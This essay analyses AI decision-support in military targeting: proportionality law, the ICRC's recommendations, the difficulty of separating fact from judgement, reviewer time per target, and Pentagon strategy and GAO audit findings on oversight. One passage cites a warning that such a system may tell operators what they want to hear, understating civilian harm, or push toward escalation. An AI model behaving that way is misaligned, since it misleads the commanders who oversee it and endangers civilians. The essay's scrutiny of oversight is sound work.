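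Under the test in ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), judges should ask whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The test concerns the harm and advantage expected when someone decides to attack, not the eventual results. The Pentagon's manual, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality*, similarly allows decisive action in doubtful cases if commanders decide in good faith on the information they have.

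The judges applied their test to the shelling of a football match in a Sarajevo suburb in June 1993. About 200 people were watching, including many children. Half of the victims were soldiers, but the judges found that an attack on such a crowd would clearly be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. They reached this finding without assigning a number to the soldiers or the children, because the case was so far from the borderline. The judgment is much less help to a commander in a closer case, such as an attack on a command post that is expected to kill four civilians nearby.

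Harm to children is also difficult for any formula to account for. *Collateral Kids*, a study of collateral damage assessment, found that armed forces give more weight to harm to children. A tool that adds up expected deaths counts a child and an adult equally unless someone chooses a number for how much more a child's death should count.

### Same estimates, different answers

Two colonels accept every figure the staff have given them. The small bomb is too unlikely to work, so they are considering the large bomb by day, which would kill four civilians. Destroying the command post would disrupt the brigade for 12 hours.

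Suppose, for illustration, that Colonel A would accept one expected civilian death for every two hours of disruption, and Colonel B one for every four. For 12 hours of disruption, A's limit is six deaths and B's is three, so only B would find four deaths excessive. Both would reject ten deaths, so they agree about the large bomb at night.

They could also disagree about whether to count the advantage if everything goes well, which is twelve hours, or the average advantage. There is an 85% chance that the command post is there and an 80% chance that the bomb destroys it if it is, so the average is 12 × 0.85 × 0.8, or about 8.2 hours. Using the average lowers A's limit to 4.1 deaths, which only just permits the attack. Better intelligence could narrow the disagreement over hours and probabilities, but it could not show which colonel's exchange rate was right.

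Real commanders do not normally write down such a rate, and the law does not require one. But experiments suggest that the disagreement is real. Daniel Statman, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues gave the same two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts on law and ethics, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 members of the American public. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the experts and officers did not agree on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. Israeli officers accepted fewer than American officers did. The participants were answering a survey, with no staff to consult and no troops at risk, so the study cannot show how much commanders would disagree in a real headquarters.

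The rule still has meaning despite their disagreement. The same study, *Unreliable Protection* (2020), found that experts and officers, unlike the public, showed good sensitivity to the relevant factors. People can agree that a more important target justifies accepting more harm without agreeing on how much more. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the same institute, concludes that proportionality should focus on how a force reaches its decision and how it investigates the harm afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up article to the study, finds that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance, and suggests looking to the ethics of character instead. Cohen's proposal is easier for an army to act on, because an investigator can check whether a commander saw the casualty estimate and considered a smaller bomb.

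### The ICRC's position on legal determinations

The ICRC accepts that software can help at every step of this case, for example by finding reports of civilians in the flats or suggesting a weapon that would harm fewer of them. Its condition is that computer outputs "can inform but must not displace the need for legal determinations". A casualty estimate of four is information the commander can use in judging whether the attack is proportionate. If a language model outputs "this attack is proportionate", the commander may read it but still has to make that judgement.

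The ICRC's main legal argument is that international humanitarian law places its duties on people. Article 57 of the Protocol supports this, since it is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people remain accountable for their decisions, and the Galić test is based on what a reasonable person would have expected from the information available. The ICRC also holds that users must assess information from all sources reasonably available, so an AI output cannot be the only basis for a legal assessment. Under that standard, a commander who approved the strike based only on the 85% figure would have failed to make a proper determination, even if the command post was there.

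The ICRC has great authority on this law, but its interpretations do not bind states. It acknowledges that the law does not explicitly prohibit or regulate military AI. The Protocol's drafters finished in 1977 and presumably assumed that humans would make these decisions. However, the Pentagon's manual takes the same view as the ICRC on who must comply.

Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, made a separate argument in 2024 about what AI can do. They wrote that AI performs well on tasks with clear goals that can be expressed mathematically, such as choosing a weapon, but that the law's qualitative evaluations cannot be turned into formulas. The example of the two colonels shows why a formula would need a value that nobody has agreed on. But a language model can produce a fluent assessment of proportionality without an explicit formula, and future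 models may produce very good ones. The ICRC's position is stronger when it rests on who has the legal duty, because that does not change as the software improves.

### How the United States and Britain describe the human role

The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" comes from the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. In an earlier paper for international talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 may lead to different wording.

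*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits in advance. "Involvement" is weaker than "judgment", because an officer who presses a button without thinking is involved. But the British policy requires human involvement in the weapon's use, while the American sentence is about what the weapon's design must allow.

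Both phrases concern weapons, so neither directly covers software that advises a person to bomb an office building, but broader commitments do. The British policy also requires clear human responsibility for every AI-enabled system and a defined means of human control throughout the system's life. Both countries have endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States drafted. The declaration calls for training that enables people to make informed judgements about using military AI and reduces the risk of automation bias.

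This gap matters more as both countries invest in targeting software. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposed a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The revised American targeting doctrine anticipates AI-initiated actions. An officer in either country who receives the output about the command post would not learn from these phrases how much evidence to read before approving the strike, or who should decide whether four deaths are too many.

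## Can fact-finding be kept apart from judgement?

An obvious way to divide targeting work is to have software find the facts and people make the judgements. This requires telling the two apart, but almost every step in the attack on the office building involved both. Scholars and officers disagree about whether the division is possible, and some think it would give machines too little to do.

### When prediction gets cheap

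The best-known defence of separating fact-finding from judgement is *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022). It argues that AI makes people more important in war by lowering the cost of prediction, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgement that prediction needs.

A Georgia Tech summary of the article divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Data are what the staff have recorded. Prediction means using data to fill in what the staff don't know, so "these trucks belong to a missile unit" is a prediction even though it concerns the present. Judgement means working out how best to act, given one's goals and values.

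Suppose the staff put the chance that the walled compound is a missile depot at 80%. One commander thinks that bombing a food warehouse by mistake would be three times as bad as leaving a depot alone, and another thinks it would be nine times as bad. If C is the cost of the mistaken attack and B the benefit of a correct one, attacking makes sense only when:

P(depot) > C / (B + C)

The first commander needs more than 75% and would attack. The second needs more than 90% and would not. They agree on the prediction and differ only in judgement. (The formula leaves out the law, which has its own rules about doubt.)

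The economic part of the argument is that when something gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheaper printers increase sales of ink. Software that makes 1,000 predictions a day gives commanders 1,000 occasions to judge how bad a mistake would be. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that good data and clear judgement may be missing in war. They also expect adversaries to target both, according to Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), which reprints part of their abstract.

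Officers often make a similar distinction. David Deptula, the retired general who doubted that civilian-protection tools would suit a war over Taiwan, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process of attack and AI that controls it. According to an article in JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers, Israel's procedures similarly use AI in the early, intelligence-gathering phase, and legal advisers later check both the facts and whether the attack would be lawful.

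Judgement can become more valuable without anyone supplying more of it. The Pentagon, for instance, had made deep cuts to its civilian protection teams before the war with Iran. Goldfarb and Lindsay could fairly reply that their theory explains this failure, since a force that adopts AI prediction without enough judgement to match should expect trouble.

They have a harder time with what comes before the prediction, when someone has to choose what the software will predict, from which data and in which categories.

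### The path of one label

Several European scholars think these earlier choices mix judgement into fact-finding before any commander sees an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the term "distributed agency" for decisions that people and machines shape together. Ingvild Bode, one of the team, argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that distributed agency is more than a straightforward problem to solve. Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that the tools do more than assist. They interpret press reports from Gaza as showing that software had a growing part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement.

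The label "military-aged male" can mix judgement into a factual description. It means a man or older boy who looks old enough to fight. A camera can sometimes show someone's sex and rough age, but "military-aged" also suggests that he might be there to fight. "Father-aged male" would often be just as accurate without suggesting this.

People used the label long before AI. On 21 February 2010, an American drone crew followed three vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, and helicopters then attacked them. The Los Angeles Times reconstructed the case in 2011 from transcripts and investigation records. Staff watching the video had reported children, but the crew doubted it, and later messages described the children as "adolescents" among a group of military-aged males. The passengers were civilians. American officials counted 15 or 16 dead, and Afghan elders counted 23, including boys aged three and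 four.

If a developer trains a model on footage and reports like these, the crew's guesses become the labels the model learns to reproduce. Our Secure Future, a programme on women, peace and security, notes that militaries reuse data from old conflicts in new ones, where clothes, weapons and the ages of fighters may differ.

The developer may then use age or sex as a stand-in for being a fighter. Blanchard and Bruun discuss this as a form of "proxy discrimination" in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Deleting the "sex" column may not remove the discrimination, because the model can find the same pattern in other data, such as who visits which workplace or café. Somebody also sets the score at which the software flags a man, and Sylvia (2025) points out that setting it low enough could make a whole campaign effectively indiscriminate.

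A reviewer who is supposed to catch the software's mistakes may check only that the person is male, as sources said happened at times with Lavender. If the software flagged a man partly for being male, the reviewer then repeats that assumption instead of testing it, and the man's name goes on the target list.

The label can also affect the records made after a strike. The Conversation's *Gaza war* compares Lavender with an American "mandate" in the drone wars that all military-aged males were potential targets. In 2012, however, the New York Times reported, citing several officials, that the Obama administration counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. This was a rule for counting the dead rather than choosing targets, but such a rule can hide mistakes in choosing them.

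Suppose a series of strikes kills 60 fighters, 25 other men and 15 women and children. Under that rule, the record shows 85 fighters and 15 civilians. Software tested against this record would appear never to have mistaken a civilian man for a fighter. Bode and Bhila (2024) warn in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* that uncorrected outputs become data for later decisions. They also cite research suggesting that people can pick up a system's bias and keep it after they stop using the system.

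No one ever had to decide that the army may attack men because they are men. Each person made a smaller choice, and most of those choices looked technical.

### What a ranking leaves out

Rankings contain value choices in their weights. Suppose software gives a command post 9 out of 10 for military effect and 6 for risk to civilians, and gives a radar station 7 and 1. It ranks targets by this formula:

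rank score = military effect − w × risk to civilians

If w is 0.2, the command post scores 7.8 and the radar station 6.8, so the command post ranks first. If w is 0.5, the scores are 6.0 and 6.5, and the radar station ranks first. More data about the targets could change inputs such as the 9 or the 6, but could not show whether w should be 0.2 or 0.5. Leaving civilians out of the formula is also a choice, because it sets w to zero.

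Showing only the top 20 of 300 targets on a screen is another choice, since a commander is unlikely to pick number 21. The software can also leave something out because it never detected it. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give the example of a tool that looks for civilians near a target but was trained on data with few people in wheelchairs. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that a tool for finding protected buildings might treat Western church architecture as typical. The estimate of civilian harm would then be too low, though nobody decided that the people the tool missed mattered less.

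One can object that none of this is unique to AI. The drone crew in Uruzgan worked without AI, and every paper map leaves things out. The criticism also depends on the distinction it seems to attack, because explaining what is wrong with "military-aged male" requires separating what the camera showed from what somebody concluded.

Dorsey, Bo, Bode and colleagues answer the first point in a 2025 submission to the United Nations, saying that complex software and greater speed limit what people can oversee, so human control is often superficial. A single choice by a developer can also affect thousands of outputs, and reviewers see the outputs but not the choice. A crew's bad guess, by contrast, usually affects one operation, and an investigator can ask the crew about it.

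The second point seems right to me as a matter of logic, but it does not rescue the simple division of labour.

Many outputs mix fact and judgement, so a force that wants to keep the two apart has to find the value choices in its software and have a commander approve them before anyone uses it. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) takes a useful first step by treating software that processes intelligence separately from software that nominates targets, since each raises different problems.

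### The case for giving machines more to do

Other writers start from how badly people judge in war. In a 2006 survey by US Army medical staff in Iraq, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. The roboticist Ronald Arkin used this survey to argue that machines could behave better than people in some situations, because they feel no fear or anger. He also cited "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to fit new information to an expected scenario, which investigators blamed in the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655. Arkin was writing about armed robots, but his argument applies at least as well to software that only advises. In *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military* (2023), Herwin Meerveld and colleagues argued more broadly for using AI to offset human weaknesses throughout military decision-making.

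Experts and officers disagree a lot about how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Part of software's appeal is that it could apply the same criteria to every case, at any hour. Somebody would have to write those criteria down first, which would let lawyers, ministers and perhaps legislators debate them before a war.

AI could also be used to challenge the commander's decisions. In an October 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Summers proposes a "live red team", an AI that continuously tests targeting recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This comes close to legal advice, and Maven reportedly already uses automated reasoning to assess the legal basis for an attack. A legal tool that outputs "lawful" encourages the commander to stop thinking, whereas a lawyer can follow up on an output such as "no one has recorded why a smaller bomb would not work".

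Wood and Rebera accept that it may sometimes be appropriate to hand oversight to a machine that never gets tired. But they argue that people can respond to a situation in ways that can't be written down as rules, and that if they could be, developers would probably have coded them already. A system might correctly identify a soldier as someone the army can attack but miss a reason not to attack.

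Robert Graves writes in his First World War memoir, *Goodbye to All That*, that he once saw a German soldier through a telescopic sight, taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to a sergeant, who shot the man. A list of lawful targets would leave out the man's nakedness, which mattered to Graves but made no difference to the sergeant, who was also human.

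The argument from rules is weaker than it looks, because software learned to recognise faces from examples even though nobody can write down complete rules for doing so. A language model might learn to raise Graves's doubt in the same way. The better objection is that developers have no agreed set of right answers for training or testing such a model, because good officers disagree.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns in *AI Decision Support Systems* that a system may give operators the answers they want, for example by understating expected civilian harm, or may systematically recommend escalation.

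A red team can be useful despite these faults, because a person can check each objection it raises. Its value depends largely on whether staff use it as a second reader or as a filter. Suppose 20 of 200 proposed attacks have a serious flaw. A lawyer who reads all 200 finds 15 of the flaws, and the software finds 14. If their misses are independent, together they should find 18 or 19. If the lawyer reads only the cases that the software flags, the lawyer will find at most 14, fewer than by reading all 200 without the software.

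### Eighty-six seconds

Summers mainly argues that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight and also attack at the speed AI allows. A thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. Summers therefore wants allied governments to agree now, before they fully integrate these systems, on which judgements should remain human, and to redesign the review process with AI's help.

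Summers most wants to protect judgements that go beyond the law. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Summers imagines a senior enemy commander in a compound who is responsible for scores of coalition deaths. The strike would be lawful, but the compound is close to a site of great cultural significance, and the commander is secretly in touch with a faction exploring a ceasefire. Killing him would almost certainly end the talks. Then he prepares to leave, and nobody knows where he is going.

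The figure of 86 seconds is the average gap between strikes. It would be the time available for each decision only if one person approved all the strikes, one after another, on the day. Twenty teams working in parallel would have about 29 minutes for each target, in addition to any work they had done before the war.

The pace of the first day in Iran was also partly a political choice, so one reply to Summers is that a force can slow down. That works well for fixed sites. The school in Minab would have been in the same place a week later, so nothing about the building required a quick decision. It works much less well for a missile launcher that can drive away, and hardly at all for an incoming missile. Summers notes that automated air defences already complete engagements without human intervention, within narrow limits that people set beforehand.

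No list of protected judgements agreed in advance will anticipate every case. A government could also promise that "a human will decide proportionality" and then give that human no time to do it. But if officials wait, companies and busy staff will settle many of these questions through default settings. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, likewise want defence ministries to settle legal requirements before developers build the systems.

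Wood and Rebera add a practical reason to choose, because they treat judgement as a resource that a person can use up. A commander with ten hours for 200 targets has three minutes for each. If 150 are routine and take one minute each, the other 50 can have nine. But someone or something has to sort the 200, and a hard case put in the routine pile will get only one minute. Summers describes a related danger, the "triage trap", in which AI can determine which options a commander ever sees. Reviewing a random sample of the routine pile at full length would show how often the sorting goes wrong.

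### Three ways to draw the line

Governments that want to agree on a division between fact-finding and judgement need a way to tell which questions belong to each. Three possible tests are whether observation could settle the question, whether the law assigns it to a person, and whether someone must answer for the result.

The legal test in Article 57 makes people responsible for verifying a target. They have to be satisfied with the answer, but the test does not specify who or what may help them reach it. Verification is largely factual, and software can do much of it.

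Accountability covers even more, because someone should answer for a false database entry as well as for a bad decision. This test is also hard to apply after an attack. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) ask who is criminally responsible when AI leads people into a targeting mistake. The candidates include programmers, procurement officers, operators, commanders and the commanders' superiors. Scharf and Bazzy warn that a human may be involved in name only. The test is most useful before an attack, when a force can still name the person who will be accountable.

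That leaves observation to do most of the sorting. Four hard cases show how well it works.

| Case | Could observation settle it? | Does the law assign it to a person? | Who should answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring hostile intent | Sometimes, but often too late | Yes, when it decides whether someone loses protection | The officer who orders the attack |
| Predicting civilian movement | Yes, by looking and counting | The estimate, no. Whether it is good enough to act on, yes | The analyst for the estimate, the commander for relying on it |
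| Ranking targets by value | The effects, largely. The weights, no | In part, as when several targets offer a similar advantage | Whoever approved the weights, and the commander who used the list |
| Recommending a strike | No | Yes | The commander |

**Hostile intent.** Four men with rifles walk towards a checkpoint at dusk. Bruun and Bo point out that people also carry rifles for hunting or celebrations, and that intent is hardest to judge where fighters wear no uniform, because the software has to rely on assumptions about behaviour. The soldiers may learn what the men intended by waiting, but may never find out if they shoot first.

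This also damages the data. Suppose soldiers meet 100 such groups. They shoot first at 40 and report "hostile intent" for all of them. They wait with the other 60, and six of those groups attack. A model trained on the reports would learn that 46 of the 100 groups were hostile, although the soldiers saw only six attack. The 40 may have looked more dangerous, but nobody can tell from the reports how many would have attacked. Software should therefore report the rifles, the distance and the direction, along with any evidence it can find of a wedding or hunting season, and the officer should judge whether the group is hostile.

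Predicting civilian movement suits software far better, because staff can check yesterday's prediction against drone footage. The result still depends on what the software counts. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes an Israeli tool that tracked mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. The organisation judged it too inaccurate for military decisions, especially given the damage to Gaza's communications infrastructure.

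Suppose a district had 4,000 residents and 1,000 active phones, and now has 100 active phones. The obvious estimate is that 400 people remain. But if damaged masts and flat batteries have cut off half of the phones still in the district, 800 people remain. If they have cut off nine in ten, all 4,000 are still there. An analyst can investigate how many people remain. Whether the district is empty enough to attack is a separate question, and people who stay after a warning keep their civilian status.

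**Ranking by value.** Central Command used Claude through Maven to prioritise targets in the Iran war (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). Software can reasonably estimate how long each strike would disrupt the enemy. The commander should set the weights and check which targets change places when the weights change. The command post and the radar station change places at a weight of 0.4, so if the commander is unsure whether the right weight is 0.3 or 0.5, the software's ranking does not determine which to strike first.

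By all three tests, recommending a strike is a job for a person, but an outright ban on AI recommendations would also rule out useful planning tools. Wording can solve part of the problem. Instead of "Strike at 2 a.m.", which contains a hidden judgement, the system can make a factual claim that staff can check: "Of the six options, this one stops supplies for longest among those with fewer than two expected civilian deaths." This also shows the limit that somebody chose, so the commander can ask why it is two.

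Even a well-worded recommendation can reflect only the information available to the software. In Summers's example, the ceasefire talks run through a secret back channel, so they may not be in any database the targeting system can search. The software could rank the strike first by every criterion it was given, and the person who knows about the talks might not be present.

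## What makes a human decision more than an approval?

Even if recommending a strike is a person's job, that person can do it by approving whatever the software suggests. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. According to Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, the law makes commanders responsible for their decisions but sets no explicit limits on where armed forces can use AI in targeting. Hegseth's statement would be true even if an officer spent five seconds on each target, although that officer would have trouble showing that they had done everything feasible to verify the target, as Article 57 requires.

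The ICRC calls a person who attacks based solely on a tool's output a "human rubber stamp". In March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether people review AI output and, if so, "at what point", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). The timing matters because someone who reviews only the final list cannot see what the software left off it.

### Five conditions for real judgement

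To judge a proposed attack, a person needs time, access to the underlying evidence, competence and the authority to refuse it. Someone must also answer for the result. An inspector or a parliamentary committee with access to the records could look for signs that any of these is missing.

| Condition | What it requires | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough minutes to read the evidence and get an answer to a question | Approvals come faster than anyone could read the file, or take the same few seconds for easy and hard cases |
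| Access to evidence | The original image, report or intercept, with its date | Reviewers approve sites without opening the image, or cannot give its date |
| Competence | Knowledge of the subject and of where the tool fails | Reviewers accept errors that inspectors have planted, or cannot name a condition in which the tool does badly |
| Authority to refuse | The power to reject a target, or to hold it until someone answers a question | Nobody ever refuses, or superiors reverse nearly every refusal |
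| Someone who answers | A named person who had real power over the decision | After a wrongful strike, the record has no name on it, or the name of someone who could not have stopped it |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. Suppose a reviewer has approved 500 targets in a row. If 2% of proposed targets have a serious flaw and a careful reviewer catches half of them, the chance of no refusals is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the reviewer is probably not checking properly. But if only 0.1% of targets are flawed, the same careful reviewer would have a 78% chance of never refusing one. Planted errors help because the inspector knows how many there are.

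Staff can open a file without reading it, so an inspector would learn more by picking a few approved targets at random and asking the reviewer what evidence there was against each one.

Competence includes knowing when to leave the software out of a decision. Owen Daniels of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, told Military Times that people exercising judgement over a military AI system need a robust understanding of its operating boundaries. For the trucks in the walled compound, they might need to know that the detector does badly in dust and that nobody has tested it on local makes of truck.

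The authority to refuse should include the authority to say "not yet". If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", an officer with a small doubt about a probably genuine missile depot will be tempted to approve the target. A "hold" button would let the officer ask for a drone pass, as long as the target could not move to the next stage until someone answered the request.

Holding someone accountable for a decision when the other four conditions are not met makes that person a scapegoat. If a captain has 90 seconds per target and no access to the images, the commander who set that pace should answer for the approvals too.

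### How much time does each target get?

Suppose 50 reviewers share 1,000 targets and each works 12 hours. Together they have 600 hours, or an average of 36 minutes per target. If two people must review every target, each can spend an average of 18 minutes on it.

| Targets | Reviewers per target | Time each reviewer has |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 36 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2 | 18 minutes |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3.6 minutes |
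| 10,000 | 2 | 1 minute 48 seconds |

The figures include no time for meals, briefings or shift handovers. If those take up a quarter of the day, the 36 minutes become 27. People in their eleventh hour of work are also likely to miss things they would have caught in their second.

A headquarters could instead start from the time a proper review takes and work out how many reviewers it needs:

reviewers needed = targets × reviewers per target × minutes per review / 720

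A 12-hour shift has 720 minutes. If opening a recent image, reading the source reports, looking for civilian sites and checking the casualty estimate take 25 minutes per target, 1,000 targets in one shift require 35 reviewers, or 70 if two people review each target. For 10,000 targets, two reviews each would require 695 reviewers. The targeting cell of roughly 20 people that matched the work of 2,000 would have about 14 minutes per target for 1,000 targets, even if its members did nothing but review.

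Armed forces prepare many targets before a war, which can make these numbers much less alarming. Suppose staff had fully developed 800 of the 1,000 targets in peacetime and needed only ten minutes to recheck each one. The rechecks would take 8,000 minutes, leaving 28,000 for the 200 new targets, or 140 minutes each. At the Iran war's average of about 340 targets a day, the 50 reviewers would have had 106 minutes per target even if every target had been new.

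There appears to be no public figure for how many people reviewed targets in that war, so outsiders cannot tell how closely these examples match what happened. Work done in advance also helps only if someone keeps it up to date, and nobody had kept the entry for the school in Minab up to date.

### What the ICRC recommends

The ICRC set out 16 preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems in April 2025. None of them binds states, but several would help create these conditions. The ICRC uses "must" for some, such as preserving human judgement and conducting legal reviews, and "should" for most of the practical measures.

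One recommendation is that developers build interfaces that let users challenge an output. Users should be able to see how the software reached its output, how much weight it gave each set of data and how current the data are, without getting more information than they can engage with. It is just as important that a challenge has an effect. If an analyst marks the compound "possible food warehouse" and it stays at number four on the list, the analyst has only left a comment. The challenge should hold the target back until somebody resolves it, and the record should show who did.

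Testing should include an enemy who uses deception and civilians who behave realistically. This is demanding because civilians react to an attack. They may run towards a damaged building to help the injured, and software exposed only to practice ranges could misclassify this as fighters gathering. Developers should also record the limits of their tests and share them with users, including whether a tool has been tested only in simulations. They should retest the tool whenever a change alters what it does.

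Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to check, before use, whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law. The ICRC wants these reviews to cover decision-support systems that influence how a force uses its weapons, and to account for automation bias. Lawyers would then have to study how tired officers use a system as well as what its software can do. A review of the software alone could pass a tool that works well in a laboratory but leads to rushed approvals in a headquarters.

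The ICRC's rule against relying on an AI output alone is hard to follow when users receive more and more of their other intelligence through the same software. An officer may check a symbol in Maven against a record that Maven retrieved, but both may come from a single source.

The ICRC also asks armed forces to consider how to maintain "tactical patience", a long-standing practice of waiting before acting, by slowing down on purpose at certain points. It does not specify which points or for how long. A good point to slow down is when staff add a site to the target list, because they usually do this well before an attack, when an extra hour makes little difference.

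After using a tool, armed forces should review how reliable it was, how people responded to its outputs and what effect it had on civilians. If the review finds a serious problem, they should be able to suspend the tool until developers have modified and retested it and lawyers have reviewed it again. Suspension will be hard once a headquarters depends on the software for everything, and a commander in the middle of a war is unlikely to switch off the only working map. It would be more realistic to let staff switch off one function, such as the ranking of targets, and to practise working without it.

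### Can a force afford to slow down?

The military objection is that the slower side loses. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran, said in a video that AI tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Officers often explain this advantage with the "OODA loop", US Air Force Colonel John Boyd's name for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A force that completes the cycle sooner can act before its opponent has understood the last move. Waiting can also lead to deaths if it gives a missile launcher time to fire at a city.

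The objection is strongest for targets that move or are about to attack. Suppose software marks 100 vehicles as missile launchers, but five of them are water tankers. A ten-minute check would prevent all five wrongful strikes, but 19 of the 95 launchers would drive away in the meantime. Whether to require the check depends on what those launchers can reach and how many people are near the tankers, and a commander can think about this before the war.

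For a fixed building, the check takes staff time but has few other drawbacks, unless the people or equipment that make it a target could leave. A force can therefore take longer over most buildings and still act quickly against launchers, which answers much of the objection.

In War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers adds that good oversight is itself a strategic advantage, because the Western alliance's influence depends partly on using force within the law and under independent scrutiny. That advantage is harder to measure than the number of targets hit in a day. There is also a plainer military reason to check. A force that "orients" itself with a ten-year-old database entry will complete the decision loop quickly but hit the wrong building, wasting a missile and a crew's time on something that was no threat.

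### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

In practice, the Pentagon has put speed first. In an AI strategy issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI not doing quite what people intend). The memo does not estimate either risk.

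Hegseth listed test and evaluation, along with data sharing, contracting and hiring, as areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. This does not abolish testing, and some test procedures are probably needlessly slow. But an official who wants more time to test how a targeting tool performs near civilians now has to explain why the extra time is not a blocker.

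The strategy also calls for suppliers' newest models to reach the force within 30 days of public release. Newer models are often better and can fix faults in older ones. But if a supplier releases four models a year, staff would have to retest the tool four times, and officers would have to keep relearning where it fails. The department will measure how fast it deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but the memo does not mention measuring how often users correctly reject an output.

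### What the government's auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the department's "Responsible AI" programme for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort. Military Times reports that 29 were still incomplete in April 2026, and that in February the division in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

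The department had reported 378 uses of AI by then, too many for three people to examine. The plan never required them to, since it leaves most of the implementation to the military services and agencies. A council where those organisations discuss problems with this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four of them told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had in that period.

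GAO also surveyed officials about ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the tool once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten selected cases out of 378 cannot show how common these problems are across the department. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because after-action review depends on someone recording what the tool did.

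Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the principles are in a memo and are not binding instructions. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage, and the department agreed to both. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out, but officials had already told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being reorganised.

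GAO's findings show that the department was speeding up its adoption of AI while it was short of the people who were supposed to help others use it well. Three Democratic senators raised a similar concern in a letter on 21 September. GAO was not studying the review of targets in Iran, so its findings don't show how carefully officers carried it out.

Congress had heard about the problem of empty approvals five days earlier. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covers decision-support systems and refers to the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The five witnesses came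 from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None was a serving official, so nobody could testify for the Pentagon about how long its reviews take. The commission is a House body that investigates human rights and cannot write legislation.

### Who is responsible for the data?

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can approve the wrong target if everyone assumes someone else has checked the records. The supplier builds the software, the data owner keeps the database, and the user relies on the output to propose or approve a target. After Minab, Palantir replied that the underlying data were not its responsibility, while some users had reportedly expected its software to flag old intelligence.

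The ICRC recommends that both developers and users ensure data are reliable, validated and representative of the place where the tool will operate. A shared duty is easy to neglect, and this one does not clearly include the data owner. An intelligence agency that keeps a database for many purposes may have had no part in building the targeting tool and never use its outputs, but usually only the agency, not the developer or user, can correct an entry.

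The January strategy could help with part of the problem. It requires every part of the department to keep catalogues of its data, and lets the chief AI office direct the release of data to cleared users with a valid purpose. Officials who refuse the office's requests must justify the refusal within seven days. Under such rules, an analyst might have found the 2019 note about the school. But wider sharing also gives people records whose weaknesses they do not know, and the memo has no rule for how old a record can be before someone must check it.

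A workable division of responsibility would give each party a job it can do. The data owner would record when someone last verified each entry and correct the errors that users report. The supplier would display that date on the screen. If the software does not check whether a record is still true, the supplier would say so there as well as in the contract. The user would have to open a recent source before adding a site to the list. If a wrongful strike followed, an investigator could then question each party about its specific duty.

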